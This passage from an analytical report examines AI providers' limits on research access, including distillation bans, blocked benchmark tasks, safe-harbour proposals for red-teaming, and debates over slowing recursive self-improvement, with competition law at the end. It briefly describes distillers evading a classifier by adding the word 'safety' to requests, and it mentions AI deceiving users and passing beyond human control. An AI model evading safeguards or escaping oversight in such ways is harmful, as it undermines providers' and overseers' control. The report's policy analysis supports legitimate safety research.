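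Researchers also have to decide how to score blocked requests. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, the safeguard blocks 20, and Fable solves 117 of the others. Fable scores 65 percent if researchers leave out the blocked tasks and 58.5 percent if they count them as failures. If Opus takes over the blocked tasks and solves 10, the combined score is 63.5 percent. These scores measure different things, so a paper that does not explain how it scored blocked tasks is hard to compare with others.

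An outside researcher who tests only Fable 5.1 could underestimate what the underlying model can do. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. It tested Fable with its safeguards on. On one benchmark, it gave Fable zero for blocked tasks, while on others, Opus models completed blocked cybersecurity and biology tasks. Fable scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, and Mythos scored 60.9 percent, though random variation may explain part of the gap.

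Defences against distillation can also block some experiments on reasoning. These experiments alter an earlier part of a conversation, keep the model's original reasoning, and check whether its answer changes. The preserved thinking that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1 prevents them on new API accounts, though accounts that already existed could still run them for the time being. A laboratory that opened its account in August could therefore run an experiment that a laboratory with a newer account cannot repeat, even though both pay for the same model.

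### Permission and research access

Customers can ask Anthropic for written permission to train models on Claude's outputs. This could work for a single project with a clear plan, but it is less suitable for an open dataset because the permission would have to cover everyone who downloads the data. Anthropic has not published criteria or a deadline for its decisions, and researchers whose work might embarrass the company have to ask it for approval.

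Research access programmes mainly provide accounts, funding or early versions of models. In 2024 Anthropic invited alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, to request API access by sending details of their position and two or three sentences about their plans. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers research groups free standard accounts and premium accounts for $15 a month. The offer falls under the ordinary commercial terms, so the scientists are not exempt from the competition clause. OpenAI's terms for education customers also contain its usual ban on developing competing models.

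OpenAI's early access programme for safety researchers has stricter terms than an ordinary account. Participants may use it only for safety research and may not "use outputs to train a model", whether or not the model competes with OpenAI. A team with early access could not use a new model's answers to train even a small detector of dangerous replies, which an ordinary business customer may do if it keeps the detector in-house. OpenAI understandably wants to keep an unreleased model from leaking through its outputs, but the rule excludes much of the training research described above.

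Anthropic also supports safety research directly. According to its Alignment Science Blog, more than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from it. The programme has produced useful research, including the subliminal learning experiments, but Anthropic pays and mentors the fellows to investigate its own priorities, so the programme does not replace access for people who choose their own questions. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes a wider trend of technology companies reducing, charging for or ending researchers' special access to data and tools.

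### The proposed safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who look for dangers in commercial models. The legal protection would be a promise by providers not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings. The technical protection would keep providers from suspending those researchers' accounts. A university or another independent body could vet the researchers so that providers would not choose who evaluates their models, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

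Progress since then has been partial. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing technical locks. It found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from the providers' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change. Longpre and colleagues followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software vulnerabilities, published a safe harbour statement for AI research, which companies can choose to adopt.

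Even if every provider adopted the 2024 proposal, it would solve only part of the problem. It would protect people who test a commercial model, such as Southen, but would do little for people who train a new model on its answers. It also does not require providers to turn off safeguards, so a researcher protected from lawsuits and bans could still get Opus instead of Fable.

### Open-weight teachers

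Open-weight models solve more of these problems than any access programme does. DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation, and a team can publish R1's full reasoning traces with its results. The team can also keep a copy of the weights, so the teacher will be the same in ten years. Lambert, who builds open models and so has an interest in their success, took the Fable episode as a reason to invest in models that researchers can "trust", "modify" and "control".

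This remedy depends on companies continuing to release strong models under permissive licences, and some recent releases have stricter licences than earlier ones. The ASF accepted Moonshot's Kimi K2 models on certain conditions but put Kimi K3 in its prohibited category. It accepted one Qwen3.8 model but rejected the largest. The new licence conditions mostly affect companies with many millions of dollars in revenue, so a university can probably still use both rejected models as teachers. A company that wants to build on the university's work may have to check the licences more carefully.

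Open-weight teacher models also cannot replace a commercial model in research about that model, such as a study of whether Claude deceives its users.

### Why providers resist a general exemption

Providers can reply that a broad exemption for research would be easy to abuse. Fraudsters exploited educational accounts and security research programmes before Anthropic tightened its checks on them. The exemption could also cover companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. DeepSeek, for example, publishes scientific papers, and its staff could truthfully describe much of their work as AI research. If a classifier allowed any request that mentioned safety, distillers could get past it by adding the word to their requests.

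This is a good argument against exempting people based on what they say about themselves, but a weaker one against exempting people whom someone has vetted. Anthropic already makes such exceptions in biology, a more dangerous field. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, "while all other safeguards remain in place", according to Anthropic. A similar programme for AI safety could require applicants to belong to a known institution and describe their project, and could limit the number of requests they make. The 59,000 questions that Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini amount to less than half a percent of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. A limit would rule out industrial-scale copying, although some risk would remain, since 1,000 well-chosen traces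 were enough to improve a model greatly.

Publication is harder to reconcile with such a programme. Other scientists need the data to check a training experiment properly, but once the data are public, any company can train on them. A provider could let researchers train on Claude's answers if they keep the answers private, but then nobody else could fully reproduce the result. Researchers who plan to publish their training data will therefore usually do better with an open-weight teacher, even if a provider offers them an exemption.

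## Do the restrictions slow risky development or concentrate power?

Anthropic limits Claude's help with frontier AI development partly to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Critics object that Anthropic still uses its best models for its own frontier research, so the limits mainly increase its lead. The limits may both delay careless developers and strengthen Anthropic.

### The two arguments

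The argument for withholding help has four premises:

1. The best AI models greatly speed up the development of new ones.
2. Some developers would release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.
3. Those developers will reach dangerous capabilities later if they cannot use the best models.
4. The delay gives governments, security teams and more careful developers time to prepare.

It follows that a provider should limit its best models' help with frontier work.

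Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai made the opposing argument in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. Spelled out, it also has four premises:

1. The best AI models greatly speed up the development of new ones.
2. The company with the best model keeps using it for its own frontier research.
3. That company determines when the most capable systems arrive, however fast the others move.
4. The others move more slowly without the best model.

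Howard concludes that the frontier still advances while the imbalance of power grows.

Defenders of the limits can reply that a long lead is useful to a careful company, which can stop to fix a problem without losing first place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

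### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research

Both arguments assume that the best models speed up AI development, so it matters how much they do so inside a leading company. The most thorough public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the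 companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of successive Claude models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison includes unreleased models, which METR dated by when most Anthropic employees could use them.

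| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main version | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these versions fit the data about equally well |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR offers two explanations for the lower figure |
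| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Brinsa adds that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which may make the later period look faster.

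METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times what it was. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

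Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and gave much the same reason for limiting Fable's help. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were also commercially sensitive. So the public must rely on METR's judgment about evidence that bears directly on whether the restrictions are needed.

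Anthropic's own statements are consistent with METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. By early November, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which it sets at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the redacted evidence. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models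 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Other leading companies also report heavy internal use. OpenAI said in November that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

### Why staff report much larger gains

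In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

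Such reports are weak evidence by themselves. Employees voted in the polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report, which Anthropic cites to support the Fable safeguard, for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

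Cotra shows how a very large gain in labour could still produce only a doubling of overall progress. Overall progress is the growth of computing power, *g*ₖ, plus the growth of software efficiency, *g*ₛ. If the total doubles while computing power grows as before, software must make up the whole difference:

$$g_k + g_s' = 2(g_k + g_s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{g_s'}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_k}{g_s}$$

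If computing power normally contributes 50% to 100% as much as software, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's result. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour because new ideas are harder to find once a company has used up the easy ones.

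The result is close to the employees' figure of twelve, but the agreement proves little because one number comes from assumed weights and the other from a staff poll. The calculation is more useful for showing that a competitor with the same model but fewer chips for experiments would benefit less. Its engineers could write code ten times faster and still spend most of the week waiting for results.

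METR also found that current models are much weaker at research judgment. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests people still choose most of the worthwhile experiments, but they can now try more of them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

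The evidence therefore supports the premise that both arguments share, at least for a company with Anthropic's staff, chips and unreleased models. METR did not measure how much an outside developer gains from buying access to Claude or loses when Claude declines a task, so anyone estimating the effect of the restrictions has to assume those numbers.

### A model with two developers

Suppose a leader starts six months ahead of its followers, where a month means the progress a developer would make in a month without AI help. The leader advances at twice the unaided pace. The followers advance at 1.5 times that pace if they have full access to the leader's public models, and at 1.1 times if they do not. If *f* is the followers' pace, the gap after *t* months is:

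$$G(t) = 6 + (2 - f)\,t$$

| | Followers with full access | Followers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's position after a year | 30 | 30 |
| Followers' position after a year | 18 | 13.2 |
| Gap after a year | 12 | 16.8 |
| Calendar months until followers reach 30 | 20 | 27.3 |

The restriction does not change the leader's position, as Howard argues, but it does delay the followers. If a model at position 30 could help someone build a biological weapon, a careless follower would reach that level seven months later under the restriction. Anthropic's argument is sound if the main danger is that many actors will have such a model, but not if it is that the first developer to reach that level will lose control of its system, because the restriction does not delay that developer.

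The gap also doubles when the followers have full access. Of the 10.8 months that the leader gains in the restricted case, 4.8 come from the restriction and six from the leader's faster pace. Lifting the restriction would reduce the concentration of power but not prevent it. Even customers with unrestricted accounts lack the leader's newest internal models and its budget for running them. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest little change in the pace of progress, apart from one jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

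### If rivalry sets the pace

In the model, the leader always goes as fast as it can. Suppose instead that the leader slows to its followers' pace once it is twelve months ahead. With full access, the followers stay close enough to keep the leader at full speed all year, and it finishes at 30. Without access, the gap reaches twelve months about six and a half months into the year, so the leader slows down and finishes at 25.2. In this case, the restriction slows the frontier by almost five months of unaided progress.

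Some evidence suggests that Anthropic would use a lead in this way. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work. Amodei notes that six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests that a longer lead would make such delays easier.

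There is also evidence against this assumption. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace in a year when it was winning the race. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may not want a leader to slow down once it is safely ahead. Competitors may also respond to being denied Claude by building their own research agents, and would then be no easier for Anthropic to restrain.

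### If followers use other models

Followers who lose access to the best model can use the second-best. If another commercial or open-weight model lets them advance at 1.4 times the unaided pace, they are 13.2 months behind the leader after a year, compared with 12 months with full access. A restriction this easy to avoid doesn't hold back careless developers or add much to the leader's power.

This is probably closer to the present than the original 1.1, because Claude's safeguard is narrow and there is no evidence that other providers have one. If OpenAI and Google adopted similar safeguards, the followers would have fewer alternatives, and both protection and concentration would increase.

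The restriction would still affect developers unevenly. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own and would lose little if Anthropic withheld Claude. The companies and universities that depend most on Claude have no frontier model, so they are the least likely to build a dangerous one soon. The restriction therefore puts the smallest burden on the developers most capable of doing harm, which is a serious weakness in the safety argument. The argument is more persuasive for a company just behind the frontier that has poor safeguards and no good research agent of its own.

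Anthropic's other decisions may matter more than the safeguard. Parekh reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. If it keeps training better models during the pause and uses them internally, outsiders will fall further behind on every task, including those the safeguard doesn't cover.

### Howard's proposal

Howard proposed a different rule. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else could use it for that work. Howard wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

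The frontier would keep advancing, because the leader could still work with its older models and the followers could eventually overtake it. Suppose the older models let the leader advance at 1.2 times the unaided pace, while the best model lets the followers advance at 1.5 times. After a year the leader is at 20.4 instead of 30, and its lead has fallen from six months to 2.4. The followers catch up after 20 months. Whichever company moves ahead must then stop using its own best model, which the former leader may start using.

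On these numbers, the rule would slow frontier development and spread power more evenly. But in practice, the leading company could easily avoid it by releasing its second-best model and using its best one privately, since rankings cover only public models. The company would also have good reason to stop selling competitors a tool it could not use itself. And the rule would give careless developers the help that Anthropic wants to withhold.

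Howard did not want anyone to adopt the rule. He wrote in the same thread that he opposed slowing recursive self-improvement and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". He was arguing that, to be consistent, a company that has the best model and says AI research should slow down ought to begin with its own use of that model.

### Limits on the developers themselves

Amodei has since moved partly in that direction. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Its November sequel proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, capability thresholds that a developer could pass only with matching safety measures, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

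The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to pass beyond human control, he calculates, the waits would delay that by 84 days in total. Even that is generous, he notes, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers would keep using the previous model. If the new model would raise their pace from 1.8 to 2 times the unaided pace, they lose 2.8 days of unaided progress in a 14-day wait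 and 18 days in a 90-day wait.

If a company produces a new frontier model every three months, a longer wait of 90 days would mean that its researchers always work with the previous generation. The proposed law would then put Anthropic in roughly the position that its own safeguard already puts outside developers in for restricted tasks. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic regains full use of its best model after two weeks, while its customers remain restricted.

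| Rule | Who may use the best model for frontier research | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI-development safeguard | Anthropic; customers only for tasks the safeguard does not restrict | In force on several Claude models |
| Howard's proposal | Everyone except the company that made it | Not adopted, and Howard does not favour a slowdown |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic, after 14 days | Voluntary experiment |
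| Amodei's proposed law | Developers, after 60 to 90 days or longer | Proposed |
| Future of Life Institute's call | Developers, within limits it has not specified | Demand addressed to governments |

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wants governments to act sooner. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) argues that governments should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", and invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. The demand to limit self-improvement is stricter than Amodei's because it has no end date, but it does not define which uses of AI to limit or who decides when the research is finished.

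That definition is difficult. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that runs from using AI to write data-filtering code, which companies have done for years, to models that build their successors with no human involvement. A company could label a good deal of capability research as safety or security work and continue it during the waiting period. Embedded evaluators might catch this because they would see how employees use the models, whereas an outsider who sees only published models would not catch it.

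Amodei wants the longer wait to bind every frontier developer and has not imposed it on Anthropic alone. Häggström finds this morally indefensible, because a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do. In the two-developer model, if only the leader waits, a careless follower may take the lead, and the frontier then advances with fewer safeguards. This partly defends Amodei's position, but the defence is weaker if Anthropic is well ahead, and it does not explain why the voluntary wait had to be as short as 14 days.

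Unlike restrictions on customers, rules that apply to the leader answer Howard's objection, because they slow the company that sets the pace. Such rules have a legal advantage if a legislature makes them, because competing companies that privately agreed to delay their products would risk breaking competition law, even if they did it for safety.

### Competition law and the clauses

Competition law could also limit what a provider may do on its own. The US Sherman Act restricts agreements, and it also prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals. Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty set similar rules for agreements and for dominant companies. A rival that challenged a competition clause as an abuse of market power would first have to show that the provider has enough market power for the rules against such abuse to apply.

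Whether an AI company has market power depends on how a court defines the market. Regulators often ask whether a company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by 5 or 10 percent. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all became 10 percent more expensive, a shop that uses one of them to answer customers' questions might switch to an open-weight model, which would suggest that open-weight models belong in the same market. A laboratory whose research depends on the best model might pay the higher price, so its lawyers would argue for a narrower market of models that can speed up frontier research.

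Even in a narrow market, Anthropic could point to OpenAI and Google as competitors. US courts rarely find a monopoly where a company has less than half the market, and EU courts normally presume dominance only from a market share of about 50 percent. A lead of a few months is also poor evidence of lasting power. METR's findings might help a complainant, because a self-reinforcing lead would be harder for competitors to overcome.

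The complainant would next have to show foreclosure, meaning that the clause shuts competitors out of the market or a substantial part of it. None of the main providers' clauses stops a customer from building a rival model with other tools, so a clause forecloses little if good substitutes exist. The combined effect is much larger if all the leading providers impose similar clauses, but the similarity does not prove that they agreed to do so.

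US law gives a company wide freedom to refuse to help its competitors. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and would not sell the rival lift tickets even at full retail price. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the court described that case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability. A developer that Anthropic turned away could argue that Anthropic was also giving up ordinary sales to weaken a rival. Anthropic could answer that it still sells the developer access to Claude for everything else.

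EU law is somewhat more favourable to a complainant. Under the test the EU's Court of Justice set out in *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company had to share a facility with rivals only if they could not do without it. The court relaxed this in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to support another company's app for finding charging points on Android Auto, Google's software for car displays. It held that the test does not apply to a platform that its owner developed for other companies to use, which arguably describes an API for software developers. The owner may still refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or integrity, but Anthropic's concern is what a customer might build with Claude's help, not damage to Claude.

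Safety is an uncertain defence in both places. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding because it feared low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was harmful. But that case concerned an agreement among competitors, and a single provider acting alone has more freedom.

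In the closest European precedent, *Hilti* (1991), a company that dominated the market for certain nail guns tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails and argued that those nails were unsafe. An EU court ruled that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products it considers dangerous when public authorities exist to do so. Anthropic could reply that it withholds only its own help, and that no authority has to approve a frontier model before release. A complainant could point to the EU's AI Act, which already sets safety duties for the most capable models.

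A ban on distillation would be easier for a provider to defend than a ban on engineering help. Courts accept that a company may stop rivals from free-riding on its investment, and a student model trained on Claude's answers arguably does that. But an engineer who asks Claude to speed up a training run copies nothing and pays for the answer. The provider must therefore defend a ban on engineering help mostly on safety grounds, and Anthropic has weakened that defense by telling developers that the flagged requests could help build competing models.

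There seems to be no public competition investigation or formal complaint about these clauses or about Anthropic's safeguard, but regulators have looked at related questions. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the large investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, and published a staff report in January 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta over a policy that kept other companies' AI chatbots off WhatsApp. A finding against Meta would only partly help someone complaining about a competition clause, because Meta's policy closed off one way for rivals to reach users, whereas a competition clause denies them a tool for building their product.
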